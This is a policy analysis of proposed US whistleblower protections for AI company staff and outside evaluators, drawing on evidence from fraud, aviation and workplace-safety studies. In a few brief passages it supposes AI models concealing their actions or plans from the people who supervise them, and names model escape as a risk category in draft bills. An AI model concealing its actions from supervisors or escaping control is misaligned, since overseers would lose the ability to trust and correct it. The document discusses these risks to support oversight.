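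The engineer also has to decide whether to speak before she knows whether she would win. Few whistleblowers are certain to win, and doubling can look like a windfall only to those who are. If the share price has tripled and she has an even chance of winning, her expected award is $560,000 if only salary counts, a quarter of her loss. If shares count too, it is $2.24 million, the same as her loss.

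A quick return to work widens the gap. Courts normally deduct what an employee earns elsewhere, and AI engineers are in demand. If she finds a job after three months at the same salary but without shares, her lost salary is $70,000 and the doubled award is $140,000. She has still lost $1.68 million of shares that would have vested over the two years.

Two years of back pay would not restore everything either. The engineer in the earlier example had 35,000 unvested shares when the company dismissed her, and 28,000 of them would have vested during those two years. The other 7,000, worth $420,000 at $60 each, depend on whether she gets her job back and her vesting schedule resumes. Gitau and colleagues suggest that courts could order the remaining shares to vest early, which would also encourage employees to report.

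The law on unvested equity is unsettled for two reasons. The first is that it is unclear whether equity counts as pay. Courts have allowed employees to recover stock options as damages in some employment disputes, but in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that options are not "wages". That case concerned state law, so a federal judge would not have to follow it when interpreting "back pay". A judge who excluded shares from back pay could still award their value as ordinary compensation, but would not have to double it.

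Courts also struggle to decide how much to award for lost shares. Unvested shares would have vested only if the employee had stayed, and she might have resigned or lost her job for some other reason. A private company's shares have no market price, and the price of a public company's shares can change quickly, as Anthropic's did after its listing. Gitau and colleagues describe how judges have called such damages speculative, which gives a company's lawyers a good argument for a low figure.

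Their amendment would define back pay to include "equity or equity-like compensation". That settles whether equity counts, but not how to value it. A company could object that it would pay millions because investors became excited about AI during the case. Valuing each batch of shares on the day it would have vested would answer most of that objection, because the employee would get what she would have received by staying. It would also stop either side from gaining by delaying the trial until the price moved.

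### Disputes over the wording

Most of the detailed criticism of the bill comes from its supporters. In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues, writing for two non-profits, proposed five categories of amendments.

The first criticism concerns the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond". The law that protects federal government employees requires only a substantial and specific danger, a test judges have interpreted for decades. Under the bill, a whistleblower would also have to address whether the company responded appropriately. No federal whistleblower law has used this wording before, and the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. A company could add a weak filter to a dangerous model, then argue that it had responded and the whistleblower had nothing to report.

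The phrase also causes a problem when an employee first reports a danger, because her manager has not yet had time to respond. If he fires her that day, the company could say she had reported a danger but not a failure to respond appropriately to it.

The phrase gives the company a chance to deal with a danger before an employee takes the matter to a senator, and it keeps managers' reasonable judgements out of court. The whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack would probably have met that standard, since executives told them that the tests had to move quickly. But Congress could get most of the phrase's benefit by requiring a failure to respond only for reports made outside the company.

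The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports that a company broke federal law, but not state law. It therefore doesn't cover reports about the laws that frontier AI companies are most likely to break, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state AI laws and protecting reports made to state regulators. This might matter a great deal to an engineer in a company's Texas office, though it would matter little to one in San Francisco, whom California's own whistleblower law already protects.

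Federal officials might object to having to interpret fifty states' AI laws, and Gitau and colleagues accept that the change would add legal complications. But the department would only have to decide whether the employee reasonably believed the company had broken the law, and federal workers are already protected when they report a breach of "any law".

#### Evaluators and visa holders

The bill's biggest gap is probably its weak protection for outside evaluators. Suppose a non-profit tests an unreleased model, and one of its researchers sees that the developer has hidden the worst results. The developer is not her employer because it doesn't pay her, so it could cancel the project without breaking the law. The non-profit could not dismiss her for reporting the problem to a regulator, which is an improvement on California's law, but it could still lose the work.

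Gitau and colleagues want to protect anyone to whom a company has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They point out that Congress made a similar correction to Sarbanes-Oxley in 2010, when it extended the law's whistleblower protection to employees of listed companies' subsidiaries. Officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary.

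Protecting outside evaluators could lead companies to admit fewer of them. The definition might also include thousands of business customers who sign a contract to try a model early. Double back pay, the usual remedy, would give nothing to a researcher whom the developer never paid, so she would need compensation for lost work instead. Congress could limit the change to people who test models for safety and let their organisations sue. That would address the last two objections, but companies could still admit fewer evaluators.

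Many AI staff need an employer's sponsorship to stay in the United States. Workers on an H-1B, the most common skilled-worker visa, generally have up to 60 days after dismissal to find another sponsor, change status or leave. The bill lets the Department of Labor take 180 days to consider a complaint before workers can go to court, so they could be in another country when their case starts.

Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing an employee's visa petition because of her report should count as retaliation. If she made a credible case, she could stay and work for up to two years, and longer if her complaint was still open. Protection would start when she filed, because winning after she had left the country would be too late. Someone about to lose her job for poor work could file a complaint to stay in the country, but officials would have to see documents showing both the report and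 the employer's response, which should exclude the weakest claims. However, the proposal is modeled on the POWER Act, which is only a bill, and Grassley could lose Republican votes by linking AI safety to immigration.

#### Going public

The bill does not protect a whistleblower who talks to a journalist. Gitau and colleagues would add protection in three situations: when earlier reports have brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, when the whistleblower reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious, and when the whistleblower reasonably believes that official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or hidden evidence. Disclosing classified information would remain unprotected.

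They call protection for direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in the United States, which is true for most private employees but not for federal ones. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal the government had fired for telling a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some overnight flights.

Companies have a serious objection, because information that reaches a newspaper also reaches their rivals and criminals. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring the competitor's staff, and could help hostile governments copy dangerous abilities. The third situation is also very broad, because many employees fear retaliation and could claim they had good reason to skip the official routes. Protecting a whistleblower who says a danger exists, but not one who publishes how to exploit it, would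 remove much of the risk.

#### Fines and gagging clauses

Under the bill, a company that retaliates would have to compensate the employee but would not be fined. Gitau and colleagues calculate that a $600,000 award would be negligible for a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. They want fines for each violation of up to $10,000 for individuals and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for organisations. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined $500 million for one wrongful demotion.

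Gitau and colleagues also want prison sentences for managers who knowingly and wilfully retaliate. The maximum would be one year, or five if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. Most AI safety reports would be about such a danger, so the five-year limit would usually apply. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and hope that the threat will deter managers. It might also deter them from disciplining a bad employee who had once filed a complaint. The fines would probably be enough, and a judge could set them well below the maximum.

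The last major dispute is about contracts. The bill would make a gagging clause unenforceable against someone who had already made a protected report, but it would not stop a company from writing one. An employee who believed the clause was binding would stay silent and never learn that it was void. Gitau and colleagues would therefore ban agreements that people could reasonably understand as restricting reports, following the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

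A company could protect itself by adding a sentence to its confidentiality agreement that says the agreement does not limit reports to the government or to managers. This would answer the objection that almost any such agreement could be misunderstood in this way. Of all the amendments, this one would be the easiest for an honest company to comply with. An official would need to enforce it, however, as the SEC enforces its own rule, because an employee too frightened by a clause to speak up is unlikely to complain about it.

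The remaining changes are smaller. One would presume retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, as California does for reports of law-breaking. Others would protect employees who help a colleague to report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. Gitau and colleagues also propose letting officials ask a judge to keep an employee in her job during the case. The airline procedure already lets the department order a provisional return to work, but courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same procedure.

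### The frontier AI bills of 2026

Other proposals in Congress would regulate AI companies directly and include protections for whistleblowers. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also supports the House version of Grassley's bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues write that the draft also included whistleblower protections, which they rank below those in Grassley's bill.

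Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split the draft to avoid sending it through as many as eight committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Crowell & Moring list incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments among the Act's main duties, but not whistleblower protection, so the draft's whistleblower terms may have been dropped in the split.

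The FRONTIER Act applies to a much smaller group than Grassley's bill. Like California's law, it covers only developers whose models pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). If Congress used the same definition for whistleblowers, the staff of a hospital or a smaller AI company would not be protected.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers to protect whistleblowers, test their models and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. The framework behind the draft covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The draft is private, so outsiders cannot compare its whistleblower clause with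 Grassley's. But it borrows language from California's AI laws, and a clause copied from SB 53 would not protect employees outside safety work, such as a billing engineer.

Anthropic's draft would help the evaluator more. It would require companies to let registered outside evaluators review them regularly, and an evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. A duty to report is easier to defend to an angry client than a right to report, because the evaluator can say she had no choice. The client could still hire a different evaluator next time.

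| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | Senators from both parties; 22 groups | House members from both parties | Anthropic |
| Main criticism | Gaps in coverage and remedies | The override of state law | The override of some state law |
| Effect on state law | Adds to it | The June draft would override state laws on building models for three years | Would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
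| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order | The Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge |

The override of state law is the main reason the larger bills are controversial. Civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups all criticised it in the June draft. The draft would have left general laws in place, so section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code should have survived. But that section protects reports of law-breaking, so its value to AI staff depends on which AI laws are in force. If Congress suspended SB 53, an engineer who found that her company had ignored its own safety framework might have no violation to report, unless the federal replacement made the same conduct illegal.

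LawAI argues the opposite for whistleblower rules, because not every important developer is in California and a single federal law would be easier for employees to understand than differing state laws. Congress can provide that benefit without overriding state law. Grassley's bill contains no clause displacing it, so an employee in New York could use whichever law, state or federal, suited her better.

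The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act may be starting to disagree on this question. Lau, Frame and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Insiders could then report violations of that requirement under Grassley's bill, as they could with other federal rules.

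### Paying people to report

Grassley's bill would compensate employees who are punished for reporting a danger, but not those who report one and keep their jobs. The SEC's programme pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects using their evidence. A reward like this could offset a fall in the value of an employee's shares, which no anti-retaliation law covers.

A reward set as a percentage of the fine would be zero when a danger breaks no law, because there would be no fine. Even where AI staff can report a breach, the reward may be too small. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so a share of 10% to 30% would be $100,000 to $300,000, while the engineer risked $2.1 million of unvested stock. Congress would have to allow much larger fines, or pay rewards from public funds, before the scheme could compete with equity.

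AI insiders can already seek a reward in some cases. If a company lied to investors about its safety tests, an insider can report it to the SEC. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. Under that law, an employee could sue a developer that faked a model's test results and sold the model to a federal agency, and would receive part of any money recovered. Neither option applies when a company has told the truth about a dangerous product.

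Business groups are the most likely opponents of rewards for AI whistleblowers. When the SEC was designing its programme, companies argued that large payments would lead staff to bypass internal channels. An AI company could add that a researcher might let a fault grow until it was serious enough to earn a reward. Supporters can answer that equity already gives staff a financial incentive to keep quiet, and a reward would only offset that incentive.

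### An office that understands the reports

Grassley's bill lists many people who may receive a report but makes none of them responsible for handling it. One is the "appropriate regulatory official", but the United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI. An engineer might send evidence about a model's hacking abilities to a senator whose staff could not judge how serious it was.

LawAI recommends a hotline or a designated government office to receive whistleblowers' reports. Federal laws on railway and lorry safety already direct an agency to set up a way for workers to report security problems. An office with secure computers and technical staff would also address some of the industry's worries about trade secrets, especially if the law protected only reports made to that office. The European AI Office already has an anonymous reporting tool, but an American version would also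 have to protect whistleblowers' jobs.

Making the office the only protected route would be a mistake. LawAI suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, as a suitable place for it. Since then, the department's handling of a chip-smuggling case has raised doubts about its independence. Lau, Frame and colleagues cite a New York Times report that its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Even so, an employee with evidence against a powerful company would want the option of going to Congress too.

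An office also needs the power to act on what it learns. Anthropic's draft would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model, but only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A model that gives good advice on conventional explosives would probably meet neither test, so it might still be released even if the engineer who reported it kept her job.

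## Whether whistleblower protection works: evidence and objections

Nobody has measured whether protecting whistleblowers makes AI safer, and SB 53 is too new to have produced evidence. But economists have studied whistleblowers in other industries for about two decades, and their results give some idea of what a law like Grassley's might change.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed the weak ones, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had exposed each one. The company's own managers or directors did so in 64 cases. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%.

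The study probably undercounts employees who exposed fraud, because a journalist gets the credit when an employee secretly tips her off. It also leaves out undiscovered frauds, so the 17% is a share of known cases only.

Of the employees who came forward and were publicly named, 82% said that as a result they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

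Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in their sample in healthcare but only 14% in other industries, and they attribute the gap to financial rewards. The US government pays for a lot of healthcare, so a hospital employee who exposes false bills can often sue under the False Claims Act and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for regulation and for healthcare's flatter management.

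Legal protection for employees had no visible effect. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, employees' share of the exposed frauds in the study fell from 18% to 13%, but that doesn't show that the act silenced anyone. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which would have cut employees' share to about 15% even if employees had exposed as many frauds as before. The rest of the fall could be chance, since the study had only 27 employee cases in total.

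### What the 40% figure measures

Campaigners often quote a higher number. Ganz and Koch, citing a 2018 law article, write that whistleblower protections "surface 40% of fraud" in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The numbers almost certainly come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body that regularly asks its members how the frauds they investigated were first detected. In its 2016 survey, tips accounted for 39.1% of cases and internal audits for 16.5%.

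These surveys cover fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for, such as a clerk paying invoices from a supplier that doesn't exist. Only about half of the tips come from employees, and most of the others come from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources. The surveys show that tips are a very common way of detecting this kind of fraud, but not that legal protection produced the tips. They also provide little evidence about cases where the company itself is at fault. Employers usually welcome reports that staff are stealing from them, but may be much less receptive to a warning that their next product is dangerous.

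### What rewards do

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. At different times, three US appeals courts made such lawsuits more profitable. Each ruling applied only to the courts in its own region, so the researchers could compare those regions with others.

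Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where rewards had gone up. The Department of Justice spent 36.5% longer investigating the average claim, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. If the extra money had mainly attracted baseless claims, those shares should have fallen. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the accounting researcher Heemin Lee found that reward programmes can also help deter fraud.

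More than a third of the whistleblowers Dey and colleagues studied said their employer had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. Their incomes were 7% to 9% lower than those of similar colleagues, a gap of roughly $6,000 a year that remained ten years later. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of such losses.

This result would not hold for a typical AI engineer. The engineer in the earlier example lost $2.1 million in unvested shares, and a $140,000 reward would replace about 7% of that. The researchers also estimated each person's income from their neighbourhood, which would miss most of the loss for someone who forfeited her shares but kept her house.

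### When losing a job costs less

Governments can also reduce what employees lose through retaliation. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, tested this using large increases in US unemployment benefits. Higher benefits reduce the income a worker loses if fired without making factories more dangerous, so any rise in safety complaints should come from workers who had been afraid to complain.

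Workers sent the safety regulator more complaints after benefits rose. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so many of the extra complaints must have been justified. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely. An earlier version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. No real law protects whistleblowers that completely, since an employee has to win her case first.

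Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, measured injuries instead of complaints. From the 1970s, courts state by state made an exception to at-will employment for workers who claimed compensation for an injury or blew the whistle. Injury rates fell by 11% to 13% in the states that adopted the exception, starting within a year, and companies complied better with safety rules. The study can't separate the effect of protecting whistleblowers from the effect of protecting workers who claimed compensation.

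State statutes passed for the same purpose did less, clearly reducing injuries only where employers faced large penalties for breaking them. Under the court-made exception, a worker could sue for punitive damages, which can far exceed her lost pay. This is some support for adding fines to Grassley's bill, and a reason to doubt that SB 53 will change much if its remedies turn out to be weak. California's common-law claim for wrongful dismissal is the kind that reduced injuries in the study.

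The court-made exception also had a larger effect in unionised companies. Unions tell workers their rights and help them file claims, but few AI researchers belong to one. The AI Whistleblower Initiative provides a little of the same help by putting insiders in touch with lawyers, some of whom charge nothing. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblower programmes or unsure that anyone will investigate a tip.

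### Boeing

Aviation is a harder test because it already has much of what AI safety campaigners want. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes detailed safety rules, employs engineers and can ground aircraft. Since 2000, federal law has also protected staff of airlines and their contractors who report breaches of those rules. Grassley's bill borrows its procedure from that law.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built Boeing's 737 MAX, warned the head of the programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes. He urged him to pause production, but Boeing continued. One 737 MAX crashed that October and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Investigators mainly blamed flight-control software that relied on a single sensor, rather than the factory errors Pierson described. His warning was a good reason to inspect the factory, but an inspection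 might well have missed the software fault.

John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina, complained that workers had left sharp metal shavings near wiring and that faulty parts had gone missing. In 2017 the FAA confirmed that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 such parts. Barnett left the company that year and filed a retaliation complaint, which Boeing contested. The case was still unresolved when he died in March 2024, in what police concluded was a suicide.

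The FAA upheld part of Barnett's warning, so he was right about at least some of the danger. But after seven years he still had no legal decision on his own treatment. A frontier AI company might release dozens of models in that time.

Congress strengthened the law in 2020 and made clear that it covered aircraft manufacturers. Four years later, an expert panel convened by the FAA reported that Boeing's managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings used to decide layoffs. An AI company that grants shares every year could retaliate in similarly quiet ways.

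The FAA received 11 whistleblower reports about Boeing in all of 2023 and more than a hundred in the first five months of 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight that January. The law had not changed, but Boeing was front-page news and the FAA had put inspectors in its factories. People probably speak up more when they expect someone to act on their reports.

### From past fraud to disputed forecasts

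A hospital's records will usually show whether it billed the government for an operation that never happened. But if an AI researcher believes her company's next model will learn to hide its plans from the people supervising it, two honest experts could read the same test results and disagree about whether she is right, and there may be no way to tell until the model is in use.

Many AI concerns are more like the hospital's. If an engineer reports that her team skipped two tests, or that the company told the public something false about the results, she is describing a documented past act. The fraud studies are a reasonable guide to such reports, though she has much more money at stake.

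Other concerns are more like a missing guard on a machine, which an inspector can see without having to prove that anyone will be hurt. The two OpenAI employees raised a concern of this kind when they told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models, and a qualified visitor could have checked their claim in a day or two. The workplace-safety studies apply best to such concerns, which makes them more relevant to AI than the fraud research.

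None of the studies covers the researcher's forecast. Her best option may be to turn part of it into checkable claims, for example that the latest model concealed its actions in 30 of 1,000 trials and that her managers ended the testing early.

A whistleblower's report also has to reach someone who can check it. The workplace complaints worked because they went to a regulator with inspectors and a rule book. An AI researcher in California would write to the Attorney General, whose office is staffed mostly by lawyers. Ganz and Koch recommend that every agency receiving AI reports have technical experts or quick access to them.

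The numbers are also much smaller. If staff at all the frontier companies together made 20 outside reports a year, a 36.9% rise would mean about seven more. No statistical study would detect an improvement in safety from seven reports, although one of them could prevent a disaster.

### Leaks, false alarms and guarded conversations

Companies object that protected reports will spread their trade secrets, and that a report about a model's dangerous ability could help somebody reproduce it. American proposals largely avoid the first problem by protecting reports to officials and managers, but not to the press. Courts go further in False Claims Act cases, keeping a new suit secret even from the accused company while the Department of Justice investigates.

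This does not protect the information from a government's own carelessness. A collection of reports on the weaknesses of unreleased models would be very attractive to foreign spies, and LawAI wants the agency that receives reports to have experience handling such material. An employee can also leave the most dangerous details out of a first report. For example, she can report that a safeguard fails without attaching the prompt that defeats it.

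Some reports will be mistaken or dishonest. An engineer who expects to lose her job for poor work could report a danger so that her dismissal looks like retaliation, and the "clear and convincing" standard would help her.

The evidence on how common weak lawsuits are is mixed. Dyck and colleagues found that they were rarer in healthcare, where whistleblowers can earn the most. But Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in an earlier version of their study of rewards, reported that only 30% of the False Claims Act cases ended in a settlement. Unsuccessful cases may have been brought honestly, but the company has to defend itself either way.

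An agency that received 50 reports a year, each taking an expert two weeks to check, would need only about two full-time staff. Stopping a release because of a false report would be more expensive. The main federal proposals guard against this by requiring a decision from the commerce secretary or a judge.

Fear of retaliation discourages weak reports, but it also silences people with real grievances. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2021) studied North Carolina after the state halved its unemployment benefits. Sexual harassment complaints became more than 30% more selective, which is consistent with victims keeping quiet because they could no longer afford to lose their jobs. An AI company that relies on fear to deter bad reports would lose good ones too.

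Another objection is that protection discourages the frank conversations that safety work depends on. If any colleague could take a remark to the authorities, a manager may stop writing down her doubts about a model or invite fewer people to discuss them.

Dey and colleagues found that when rewards rose, the share of whistleblowers who had first complained inside the company did not fall. That is reassuring about formal complaints, but we can infer little from it about what managers write in emails. The study also covers only people who eventually sued. McCombs School of Business's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan suggesting that oversized payments can discourage internal communication and delay repairs.

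A law can reduce this problem by protecting internal reports as strongly as external ones, as Grassley's bill would. The Dodd-Frank Act instead gives an employee who fears retaliation a reason to go to the SEC before talking to her manager. Some loss of frankness is still likely, probably worst at companies where staff already distrust their managers.

### Reports that nobody has to act on

Even a protected report may achieve nothing. In most of the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, the whistleblowers said their employer had ignored their report. Only 6% said the employer had opened an internal investigation. These accounts come only from people who sued, so they leave out cases where the company listened and no lawsuit followed.

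A rough formula shows why protection does less when there are no rules to enforce. A company's financial reason to fix a fault is about

p × K

where p is the chance that somebody reports the fault and K is what the report would cost the company. Whistleblower protection raises p. If K is a fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, then doubling p from 10% to 20% raises the expected cost from $100,000 to $200,000. That is very little to set against a delayed release. If the danger breaks no rule, there is no fine at all, and K consists of bad publicity and perhaps later lawsuits.

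This may be why protection reduced injuries in factories, where a complaint could bring an inspection and an injury claim could raise the employer's insurance premium. Ganz and Koch concede that an agency with the power to act is as important as the protection itself. They also want deadlines like those in the EU directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and a substantive answer within three months.

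A report can have some effect even when nobody has to respond to it, because managers who have received a written warning can't easily claim later that they did not know. For example, California's case against OpenAI depends partly on whether the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, and the employees' emails about poor monitoring could help show that it was.

Some people would therefore put rules on testing and release first and treat whistleblower protection as a minor addition. The fraud data partly support this view. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected employees, but it also banned auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited and had independent directors appoint them, which made it harder for auditors to ignore fraud. The share of exposed frauds that auditors uncovered then quadrupled. Several reforms took effect at about the same time, so no one can say which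 caused the increase.

Outside evaluators are AI's closest equivalent to auditors, and they face a similar commercial risk. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client that year, compared with about 15% of those whose client was exposed by somebody else. A law requiring independent testing would need to protect evaluators from this risk, for instance by not letting the company's managers choose the evaluator.

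Such a law would still depend on insiders, because an evaluator may not notice that somebody has removed the worst results. The engineer who ran the tests would know, and the testing rules would work better if she had some protection.
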